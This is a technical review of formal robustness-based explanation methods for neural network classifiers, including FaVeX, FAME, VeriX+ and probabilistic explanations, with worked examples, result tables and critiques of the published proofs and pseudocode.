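Merging neurons makes each query easier, but some queries on a large network still time out. The usual algorithms then keep the feature fixed. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, can instead sort the features into three groups:

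- An invariant feature is free, because the verifier has proved that it can vary along with the other invariant features.
- A counterfactual feature is fixed, because the verifier found an adversarial example when it was free.
- An unknown feature is one on which the verifier timed out.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features. It is sufficient because only the invariant features are free, and the verifier has proved that they can all vary at once. While the algorithm is running, however, later queries let the unknown features vary too. De Palma and colleagues call the result a verifier-optimal robust explanation because the groups depend on what a particular verifier can decide.

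The example uses a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The l∞ radius is 0.6. The algorithm tries the features in order from 1 to 9, and the first five are invariant under both approaches.

| Feature tried | Free features, standard approach | Outcome | Free features, unknowns vary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1–6 | Adversarial example: fix 6 | 1–6 | Adversarial example: 6 is counterfactual |
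| 7 | 1–5, 7 | Timeout: fix 7 | 1–5, 7 | Timeout: 7 is unknown |
| 8 | 1–5, 8 | Proof: free 8 | 1–5, 7, 8 | Adversarial example: 8 is counterfactual |
| 9 | 1–5, 8, 9 | Timeout: fix 9 | 1–5, 7, 9 | Adversarial example: 9 is counterfactual |

The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}, and only feature 6 has an adversarial example. When the unknown feature varies, the explanation grows to {6, 7, 8, 9}, but three of its four features have an adversarial example.

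Both effects have the same cause. After a timeout, the standard approach fixes the feature again, and its next query covers a region much like the one that just timed out, so several hundred timeouts can occur in a row. If the unknown features stay free, the region grows with every timeout until it contains adversarial examples that an attack can find easily. A larger region is also harder to prove safe. Once there is an unknown feature, a later feature can become invariant only if the verifier proves robustness over a region that includes the one where it timed out, which is why feature 8 is no longer free.

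The example also contradicts the formal definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove robustness when any other single feature is added to the invariant ones. The standard run proved robustness with feature 8 added, yet the final explanation fixes feature 8. The paper's theorem that FaVeX always meets the definition is therefore wrong as stated. The explanation is still sufficient, but the set of invariant features may be smaller than it could be.

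### What a counterfactual feature establishes

If the verifier is complete, no feature is unknown and the result is an ordinary minimal explanation. If some features are unknown, the adversarial example for a counterfactual feature may also change the unknown features. So, unlike in a minimal explanation, the example does not prove that the counterfactual feature is necessary.

De Palma and colleagues regard the counterfactual features as the more important part of the explanation. Whether they are depends on whether an adversarial example exists when all the invariant and unknown features vary together, which the verifier could not determine. If none exists, the counterfactual features are sufficient by themselves, and they are minimal because freeing any one of them allows an adversarial example. If one exists, the same adversarial example turns up whichever extra feature the algorithm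 frees, so finding it gives no information about that feature. In the nine-feature example, {6, 8, 9} is a minimal explanation if features 1 to 5 and 7 can safely vary together.

The traversal order also affects the division into groups. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, two orders gave explanations of almost the same total size, 733 and 736 pixels, but one order put 467 pixels in the counterfactual group and the other put 522.

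### How FaVeX reuses earlier queries

Consecutive queries usually differ by a single free feature, so FaVeX carries over work from one to the next in two ways.

The first is to reuse branches. Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces, and FaVeX saves the final pieces and starts the next search from them instead of repeating the splits. This is sound because the pieces still cover every combination of signs, and the verifier computes new bounds for each one. The published pseudocode omits the piece that the verifier is working on when time runs out, which would leave a gap in the coverage. The implementation avoids this by not reusing pieces from a query that timed out.

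Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse conclusions from earlier queries instead of starting points. Their verifier records combinations of ReLU signs that it has ruled out and skips them in later queries. Skipping them is valid only when the new region lies inside the old one, since a combination that is impossible while 100 pixels vary may become possible when 101 do. When the verifier is used to compute an explanation, narrower regions arise only after a failed attempt to free a group of features, which limits how much it can reuse. On traffic signs with no distance limit, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any recorded combinations after a failed attempt. For those 70, reuse reduced the average size of the explanation reached within the time limit from 849 to 844 pixels.

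FaVeX's second shortcut is a restricted attack, which varies only the newly freed feature, whereas an ordinary attack searches over all the free features. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous search. In the three-feature example at radius 0.45, suppose features 2 and 3 are already free and the previous search ended at (1, 1.45, 1.45). When feature 1 becomes free, lowering x₁ alone gives the adversarial example (0.55, 1.45, 1.45). If the restricted attack finds nothing, the verifier continues with its normal search, so the shortcut does not weaken the guarantee.

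FaVeX also changes how it groups features. It begins with the binary search of VeriX+ but allows each group query only a tenth of the usual time. After the first failure on a single feature, it tries the remaining features one at a time, because few large groups are then likely to pass. The next table gives the average seconds per explanation as these changes are added one by one.

| Network and images | One at a time | Binary search | With branch reuse | With restricted attack | Full FaVeX |
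|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs, traffic signs | 688 | 477 | 275 | 55 | 30 |
| 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 111 | 25 | 14 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

On the small networks, FaVeX is 14 to 16 times as fast as binary search and returns explanations of the same size. On the large networks, branch reuse makes almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many ReLUs, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next. Binary search is slower on these networks than trying features one at a time, because the explanations are large and most groups of features fail. On CIFAR-10, the full algorithm is only 5 percent faster than trying one feature at a time.

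### Results on networks with 230,000 ReLUs

The largest network in these experiments, CNN-7, has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. The largest that SwiftXplain explained has about 95,000 neurons. CNN-3, a smaller version of CNN-7, has about 25,000 ReLUs. The table compares the standard treatment of timeouts with FaVeX's three groups. Both use the same algorithm and verifier, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7.

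| Network and images | l∞ radius | Explanation, standard | Explanation, three groups | Counterfactual features | Minutes, standard | Minutes, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 0.25 | 247.8 | 254.7 | 160.3 | 45 | 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 462.1 | 210.4 | 150 | 19 |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | 452.0 | 456.7 | 207.3 | 239 | 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 733.3 | 467.0 | 425 | 109 |

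The standard approach found no adversarial example for any pixel on either network, even after seven hours per image. Letting the unknown features vary produced hundreds of adversarial examples in about a quarter to a third of the time on CNN-7. The explanations grew by less than 3 percent, so the increase in size seen in the nine-feature example was small in practice.

On CNN-7, the digit explanations contain 457 of 784 pixels on average, including 249 unknown pixels, for which the verifier could not determine whether they can vary safely. If all the unknown pixels could vary safely, 207 pixels would be enough.

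These networks are also unusually easy to verify because they were trained for provable robustness. De Palma and colleagues call them small compared with the networks used in many real applications. Three images are also too few for precise averages.

### Why separate checks cannot free a group

FaVeX still settles most features one at a time when the explanation is large. It would be unsound to test all the features in parallel instead, each with the others fixed, and then free every feature that passes. Features 1 and 2 of the running example are a counterexample at radius 0.45.

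The gap 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, which is 2 at the original input, must not fall below zero.

| Free features | Smallest possible gap | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 0.55 − 1 − 1 = 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 × 1 − 1.45 − 1 = 1.55 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 4 × 0.55 − 1.45 − 1 = −0.25 | No |

Separate checks are enough for keeping several features fixed at once, as in SwiftXplain's group test.

### How FAME certifies a batch

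FAME, from Boumazouza and colleagues, frees features in batches by measuring how much each could contribute to a change of class. It uses CROWN, a fast method that bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input. For each rival class i, CROWN provides weights wᵢ and a constant dᵢ such that, for every input x in the region,

(logit of class i) − (logit of the current class) ≤ wᵢ · x + dᵢ.

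Let bᵢ be the value of the right-hand side at the original input v. If it is negative, −bᵢ is the room left before class i might catch up. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to the bound by moving within its allowed range. Under l∞ this is the absolute value of the feature's weight times ε, or less if the feature reaches the limit of its range first. For a batch A of features, the certificate is

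Φ(A) = the maximum, over all rival classes i, of bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over the features j in A.

If Φ(A) is zero or less, all the features in the batch can be free at the same time, because the sum allows for their worst-case effects combined.

The running example has one rival class, with b = −2 and contributions of 1.8, 0.45 and 0.45 from features 1, 2 and 3. For features 1 and 2, Φ is −2 + 1.8 + 0.45 = 0.25, which is positive, so the certificate correctly fails. For features 2 and 3, Φ is −1.1, so both can be freed, leaving the explanation {1}. The bound is exact here because the gap is linear. For a neural network it is usually loose, so FAME keeps some features fixed that could be freed.

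Finding the largest batch is a knapsack problem with a capacity of −bᵢ for each rival class. With a single rival, taking the features that use the least capacity first gives the largest batch. With several, the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it divides the capacity used in each class by that class's total capacity, then takes the feature whose largest ratio is lowest. The paper's example has two rivals, with capacities of 10 and 20.

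| Feature | Costs | Share of each budget | Worst share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 and 4 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.3 and 0.15 | 0.3 |

The rule takes feature 3 first and then feature 1. Feature 2 stays fixed because adding it would bring the first rival's total to 12, which is over budget. In a single round on the main test networks, greedy batches left at most nine more features fixed on average than an exact solver's batches did, and took about a tenth of the time.

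### Limiting how many features vary

The bounds depend on the region for which CROWN computes them. If every pixel may vary, they can be so loose that bᵢ is positive even at the original input, and the certificate then cannot free any feature. FAME avoids this by considering only inputs in which at most m features change. When it bounds a neuron, it then counts only the m largest contributions. The resulting bounds are valid for any batch of up to m features.

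FAME tries every value of m and frees the largest batch of features it can certify. It then recomputes the bounds for a region in which those features vary freely along with up to m others, and looks for another batch. When it finds no more batches, it tests the remaining features individually with CROWN.

The algorithm is sound only if each batch contains no more than m features and the sum keeps the costs of features freed in earlier rounds. The published pseudocode ensures neither. It checks the batch size before adding a feature, which allows m + 1 features, and it starts each round with an empty sum. In the running example, resetting the sum would let it free feature 2 in one round and feature 1 in the next, which is unsafe. The proofs count the features freed earlier, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up rather than in the program.

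Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an abstract minimal explanation. It is sufficient for the real network, but minimal only in the sense that CROWN cannot free any other feature. FAME can then find a truly minimal explanation in an optional second phase, where an attack first identifies features that must stay fixed and VeriX+ then tests the rest with the exact verifier Marabou.

### FAME compared with VeriX+

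Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four of the networks from the VeriX+ experiments, at the same radii of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The table gives the average number of fixed features and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME with exact second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 280.2 in 13.9 s | 225.1 in 8.8 s | 224.4 in 13.7 s |
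| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 in 56.7 s | 122.1 in 5.6 s | 113.5 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, dense | 313.4 in 56.2 s | 332.7 in 5.3 s | 332.7 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 in 185.0 s | 322.4 in 7.4 s | 322.4 in 138.1 s |

FAME with bounds alone is faster than VeriX+ on every network, by a factor of 25 on the last. On three of the four, it also returns smaller explanations, even though VeriX+ is designed to return minimal ones. This can happen because minimal explanations can differ in size. In the running example at radius 0.45, deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 returns {2, 3}. If a weaker verifier failed to free feature 1, deletion would then free the other two and return {1}.

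The dense traffic-sign network is the exception, with FAME fixing about 333 features and VeriX+ about 313. Boumazouza and colleagues explain that when FAME cannot certify a batch, it falls back on a binary search with CROWN, which can free fewer features than Marabou. But the exact second phase removed almost nothing from these explanations, so they contain few unnecessary features. FAME seems to have found different, larger explanations. More strangely, a single round of FAME left only 243 features fixed on this network. Further rounds can only free more features, yet the average after several rounds is 333, and the paper does not explain why.

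FAME's size advantage on digits depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues, who developed VeriX+, reported averages of 179.5 and 100.8 pixels for the two digit networks at the same radius, both smaller than FAME's. The experiments may have used different images, but FAME's explanations are not clearly smaller than those VeriX+ can produce. FAME's speed advantage is better supported because both methods ran on the same laptop processor, though only on small networks.

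### What "distance to minimality" measures

Boumazouza and colleagues define the distance to minimality as the number of unnecessary features left in an abstract explanation. They report averages of 44.21 for the dense digit network and 104.09 for the convolutional one. These figures suggest that a fifth of the features in the dense network's explanations, and most of those in the convolutional network's, are unnecessary.

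The second phase, however, removed an average of only 0.7 features from explanations on the dense network (from 225.1 to 224.4) and 8.6 on the convolutional one (from 122.1 to 113.5). The reported distances equal the sizes of the candidate sets, which apparently contain the features that the attack could not show to be necessary. The distances are therefore an upper limit on the number of unnecessary features.

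| Network | Candidate features | Features removed by the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| Traffic signs, dense | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 219.6 | 0.0 |

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, the second phase took about 130 seconds per image and removed nothing, so it only provided evidence that the explanation was already minimal. A small distance doesn't mean that the explanation is close to the smallest one, because the distance counts only the features that could be removed from this particular set.

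### The CIFAR-10 ResNet

Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a network from the verification competition with five convolutional layers and connections that skip over some of them. It has roughly 6,000 ReLUs, far fewer than CNN-7, but its training used adversarial examples instead of provable bounds, and so aimed less at easy verification. The test covered 100 images of 1,024 pixels each, with a radius of 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou timed out or ran out of memory every time.

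A single round of FAME freed 5.5 pixels on average, because the initial bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds with a limit on how many pixels could vary freed 476.4 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The greedy rule again did almost as well as the exact solver, which freed 477.8.

The paper reports an average of only 240.8 free pixels for the full method, which adds the tests of individual pixels. Those tests can free more pixels but never fix one again, so the two averages cannot describe the same runs on the same images. The explanation for a photograph contains about 548 pixels by the first average and 783 by the second.

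## What the explanation tells a person

In the running example at an l∞ radius of 0.45, a user who sees the explanation {1} knows that if feature 1 stays fixed, no change of up to 0.45 in each of the other two features will alter the class. A second user can check this by running the same query on a different verifier. A user can also check that every feature in an explanation is necessary by running the classifier on one adversarial example per feature.

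Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that high-risk uses require explanations that a human decision-maker can validate independently. A heuristic explanation may fit both an approved and a declined loan application. An exact explanation rules this out within the radius. But checking an exact explanation requires full access to the model, which a regulator might get but a loan applicant probably won't. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) points out that such access may reveal sensitive information.

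The norm and radius also give "local" a definite meaning. LIME also explains a decision near the input, but how near depends on how it draws its samples. *VeriX* gives the example of a skin-diagnosis model for which a heuristic explanation might name only the patient's lesions, even though patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. An exact explanation cannot name only the lesions if a change in skin tone within the radius would change the diagnosis.

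### Stability and reasons

A user who asks why the classifier chose a class may want to know more than what happens when the input changes. This is clearest when the explanation is empty, as with a handwritten 0 in *VeriX* for which every pixel is free at a radius of 0.01. The network must have used some of those pixels to recognize the digit, but the explanation includes none. Wu and colleagues found that 4 percent of the digits that an ordinary network classified correctly were locally robust at radius 0.05. Training on adversarial examples raised the figure to 52.3 percent. A network that resists attacks better therefore has more empty explanations at the same radius.

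*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* presents sufficient reasons as insights into what caused a decision. For example, one reason a university admitted Susan is that she passed the entrance exam and has good grades. This means that every possible applicant with the same exam result and grades would be admitted. With a distance limit, the claim covers only those who also resemble Susan in everything else. *Unifying Formal Explanations* relates sufficient sets to semi-factual explanations, which describe changes that leave the prediction as it was. It is safer to read a distance-restricted explanation this way, to mean that the decision would have been the same even if the other details had been slightly different. Contrastive explanations add which details could have changed the decision.

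The guarantee covers the class but not the explanation, so two similar inputs can have different explanations. At (1, 1, 1) and radius 0.45, the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. At (0.9, 1, 1) and the same radius, the gap 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ is only 1.6, and changing feature 1 alone can reduce it by 1.8, so {2, 3} is no longer an explanation and only {1} remains.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measured this effect for a related method. The method uses an attack program to pick the features that, once fixed, make the prediction hardest to change, so it offers no proof. For each digit, they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the neighbour whose top fifth of pixels differed most from the digit's own. On average, the two selections shared only 39 percent of their pixels. They suspect that much of this difference comes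 from the network, whose own predictions are sensitive to small changes.

### How studies choose the radius

Explanations change with the radius, and researchers have used very different radii for the same kinds of images. The table gives l∞ radii from experiments described in this and earlier sections.

| Work | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
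| *VeriX* | 0.05 | 0.005 | |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Izza and Marques-Silva | 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.008 to 0.15 | |
| De Palma and colleagues, larger networks | 0.25 | | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The radii for digits differ by a factor of 25, and those for photographs by a factor of about 60. *VeriX* calls the choice "non-trivial", because almost no pixel can be free if the radius is too large and nearly all can if it is too small. For the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, it likens its radius of 0.05 to a modest change in brightness due to the weather, though real weather can change a picture far more. For text, La Malfa and colleagues preferred boxes of neighbouring words to a radius, partly because the number of neighbours was easier to interpret and partly because the boxes made verification faster.

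A badly chosen radius can hide a feature from the explanation. Suppose a loan application codes sex as 0 or 1, and the l∞ radius is 0.1. Switching sex changes the input by 1, which is outside the radius, so sex can't change even when it is left free. No minimal explanation will include it, however heavily the classifier relies on it.

Showing many radii at once avoids having to choose one. *VeriX* draws a colour map that starts at a radius of 1, where pixels can take any value, and adds the pixels that become free as the radius shrinks. The map still depends on the traversal order. In the running example, feature 3 could become free at radius 2, feature 2 at radius 1 and feature 1 at radius 1/3. Features 2 and 3 have identical roles in the classifier, but whichever the algorithm tries first gets the larger radius.

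### Several explanations for one decision

Wu and colleagues show how much the order matters with an example of a "30 mph" traffic sign. The older *VeriX* order produced an explanation of 276 pixels, largely scattered over the background, while the newer order produced one of 117 pixels, concentrated on the number. They write that the second makes more sense. It does look more sensible, but both meet the definition. A user who saw only the first might conclude that the network relied on the background.

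Since each explanation can be reached by some feature order, a company could also choose an order whose explanation leaves out an awkward feature. Asking about the feature directly avoids this. La Malfa and colleagues let the user forbid chosen features. If every sufficient set contains a forbidden feature, changing the forbidden features alone can change the class, and they call the decision biased. A single verifier query, with all other features fixed, can test for this. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* shows that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased on other inputs.

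*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) suggests choosing between explanations by the lowest confidence each one guarantees. If the gap is the measure of confidence in the running example, fixing {1} at radius 0.45 guarantees at least 1.1, while fixing {2, 3} guarantees only 0.2. {1} is therefore the better choice for a user who wants a safe margin. Demanding more confidence can make explanations longer, because it generally requires fixing more features.

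### How much of an image an explanation covers

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for a person. Image explanations are far larger. Those from Wu and colleagues contain, on average, between 13 percent of the pixels, on a convolutional digit network, and 54 percent, on CIFAR-10 photographs. De Palma and colleagues reached 58 percent on their largest digit network.

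People don't read pixels as a list, so a limit of nine may be the wrong standard for pictures. *VeriX* found that explanations of traffic signs often trace the content of the sign, such as an arrow or the number 50. Its explanations of digits also include parts of the black background, which tools that highlight only the pen stroke leave out. The network depends on certain black pixels staying black, because a handwritten 2 could turn into a 0 or a 3 if they became white.

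When an explanation contains too many pixels, the shape is no longer visible. De Palma and colleagues show an explanation of one digit that they consider too large to be meaningful. Their three-group version has few counterfactual pixels. In this single image, they interpret those pixels as suggesting how the digit could turn into another.

### Unrealistic inputs

A ball around a photograph consists mostly of images with speckle that no camera would produce. *VeriX* suggests choosing a radius for which every adversarial example comes from the data distribution, but a radius alone can't ensure this, because the ball lets each pixel vary independently. The unrealistic images belong in the ball if the concern is an attacker, who can submit any input. For other users, they make explanations longer than necessary.

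Constraints on the inputs remove some of the excess, as Gorji and Rubin proved for classifiers with yes-or-no features, but the constraints are hard to know. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* extracts rules from the training data and reports which ones each explanation used, so that a person who doubts the explanation can check them. A rule that holds throughout the training data may fail for the next applicant, and the explanation's guarantee would then fail too. The approach suits tables of data, but rules that separate natural photographs from noise are much harder to write.

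### Explanations that hold with high probability

Another way to shorten an explanation is to accept some exceptions. Subercaseaux and colleagues study classifiers of yes-or-no features and call a set S a δ-sufficient reason if

Pr[κ(z) = κ(v)] ≥ δ,

where z agrees with v on S and takes random values elsewhere, with every combination equally likely. There is no distance limit, and δ = 1 gives the ordinary unrestricted definition.

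An explanation that only has to hold with high probability can be much shorter than an exact one. In one example, a linear classifier has 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000 and the others each have weight 1. The classifier returns class 1 if the weights of the features equal to 1 add up to at least 1,250. For the input in which every feature is 1, an exact explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. Fixing the first feature alone keeps the class with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 features will be 1 in a random input and only 250 have to be. An attacker can still change the class by setting 750 of them to 0. The short explanation is therefore useful when the other features vary at random, but it gives no protection against an adversary.

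Fixing more features can also weaken a probabilistic guarantee, but never an exact one. Another example classifier has weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5, and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1).

| Fixed features | Probability that the class stays the same |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | 3/8 |
| {1, 3} | 7/8 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 1 |

Feature 2 has the value 0, which counts against the current class, so holding it fixed lowers the probability of that class. The usual test for minimality then fails, because removing any one feature may leave the probability too low even though removing several would not.

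The computation is harder too. For decision trees, an exact minimal explanation is easy to find, but Subercaseaux and colleagues report that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal one for δ below 1 unless P = NP. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) lists a result showing that approximation is also hard. With d features, finding an explanation guaranteed to be within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size is NP-hard for every α above 0, for both neural networks and decision trees. This is almost the worst possible result, because returning all the features already achieves a factor of d.

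In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues made the problem manageable for decision trees by asking only that no single feature be removable. Such sets take polynomial time to compute, and in their experiments most turned out to be fully minimal anyway. For linear classifiers, Subercaseaux and colleagues relax the probability instead. Their argument is that a bank customer who asks for a 95 percent guarantee would hardly mind getting 94.9997 percent. The algorithm has three steps:

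1. Pick a threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, where ε is now the tolerated error in the probability and not a distance.
2. Rank the features by how strongly their current values support the class.
3. Use binary search to find how many of the top features must stay fixed for the probability to reach the threshold, estimating each probability from random samples.

The threshold is random because sampling cannot tell whether a probability lies just above or just below a given value. A random threshold is unlikely to fall that close to any probability the search has to compare. Apart from logarithmic factors, the running time is proportional to d/(ε²γ²), where γ is the accepted chance of failure.

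The bank example also shows a weakness in the definition, which counts all combinations of the remaining features equally. Subercaseaux and colleagues interpret the guarantee as meaning that 95 percent of applicants with the same profile would be rejected, but the true share could be much higher or lower because real applicants are not spread evenly over those combinations.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* limits the guarantee to a finite sample of inputs, so explanations can be computed in polynomial time without seeing inside the model. However, new data can invalidate an explanation. In the paper's example, {1} and {2, 4} explain the class of (1, 1, 1, 1) on a small dataset. A larger dataset includes (1, 0, 0, 1), which has the other class, and the explanations become {1, 2} and {2, 4}.

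### Explanations of text

La Malfa and colleagues explained 40 texts from each of three collections, two of film reviews (SST and IMDB) and one of Twitter messages. Their networks labelled each text as positive or negative, and had at most about 20,000 parameters and five-dimensional embeddings. Most tests used the boxes around each word's k nearest neighbours. The researchers trained the embeddings on sentiment, so words with a similar sentiment lie close together. A word such as "wonderful" could therefore be left out of the explanation if all its neighbours are positive, even though the label depends on it.

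In tests with a ball around each word, explanations got longer as the radius grew, from a reported 5 ± 5 words at radius 0.01 to 7.5 ± 2.5 at radius 0.1. The faster of two algorithms took 8 ± 8 seconds at the smaller radius and 2,540 ± 2,539 seconds at the larger one, where some texts took over an hour and others about a second.

The explanations exposed faults in the networks. One network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and La Malfa and colleagues concluded from the explanation that the network had reacted to "not" without recognizing the double negation. Explanations of less accurate networks tended to include irrelevant words such as "film" and "and". For a review of the film *Frida*, no sufficient set left out the names of the people who made it, so replacing the names alone could change the label. But the box for that test covered each word's 375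 nearest neighbours, so the replacement could be a very different word.

They also checked whether the rules from Anchors were sufficient within boxes of 15 or 25 neighbours.

| Network and texts | Average precision of the anchors | Anchors that are sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, SST reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Dense, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

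The two columns measure different things. Anchors estimates precision by replacing words with others that a language model proposes, whereas the verifier checks every point in the box, and most of those points do not correspond to words. An anchor can therefore fail the verifier's test even if it fails on no actual sentence. La Malfa and colleagues also use their method to repair anchors by adding the fewest words that make them sufficient.

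### Explanation size as a warning sign

A person can use the size of an explanation without reading it, because Wu and colleagues found that explanations are larger when the network is wrong or under attack. The table gives average sizes in pixels for two dense digit networks at radius 0.05, excluding images where the network is locally robust.

| Images | Prediction | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
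|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 177 | 128 |
| Original | Wrong | 399 | 311 |
| Attacked | Correct | 466 | 299 |
| Attacked | Wrong | 562 | 536 |

A likely reason is that such images lie close to the boundary between classes, where more pixels have to stay fixed.

To test whether explanation size helps detect errors, they trained a simple classifier on explanation size and the network's confidence, using 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions. The classifier was correct in 82 percent of test cases for digits and 73 percent for traffic signs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Errors are rarer in practice than in this balanced sample. On a network that is right 93.76 percent of the time, like the ordinary one in the table, a detector that is 82 percent accurate on both correct and wrong predictions would raise about three false alarms for every real error.

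Explanation size worked better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all in greyscale and at the same size. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen traffic sign did 98 percent of the time. Both results were better than those from the network's confidence. However, telling photographs from handwritten digits is an easy version of the task. An explanation for this network also takes about 42 seconds on average to compute, while the confidence requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

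### Comparison with heuristic tools on images

*VeriX* compares its explanations with those from Anchors and LIME on the same two kinds of images.

| Tool | Digits, pixels | Digits, seconds | Traffic signs, pixels | Traffic signs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriX* | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

The exact explanations are smaller but take 13 to 109 times as long to compute. Their guarantee holds only within radii of 0.05 and 0.005, which is a much weaker requirement than the one *VeriX* applies to Anchors. *VeriX* tests Anchors by keeping the highlighted part of an image and replacing the rest with parts of other images. After 1,000 replacements per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations had preserved the class every time. In one case, a "keep right" sign with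 a new background was classified as "yield" with 99.92 percent confidence. *VeriX* lists 100 percent for its own explanations, but this covers only changes within its own radius and does not show how they would fare with a new background.

### Studies with people

No published study appears to have tested whether distance-restricted explanations help people understand a classifier or make better decisions with it. Wu and colleagues name usefulness to humans as a question for future work.

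The closest evidence is a study by Hsieh and colleagues of their attack-based method. They asked 30 people with a computer science background to mark the five to seven words in a sentence that mattered most for its correct topic. Ten people marked each of the 30 sentences. Hsieh and colleagues then scored several explanation methods by how well their top words matched the ones people marked most often. Their method had an average precision of 0.76, against 0.73 for the best alternative, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.25 for random words. Anchors did better on the single top word, scoring 0.93 against 0.83 for their method.

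The participants marked words for the correct topic and did not judge or use any explanation. The network was right only 71 percent of the time, and when it relies on the wrong words, an accurate explanation should differ from the words people marked.
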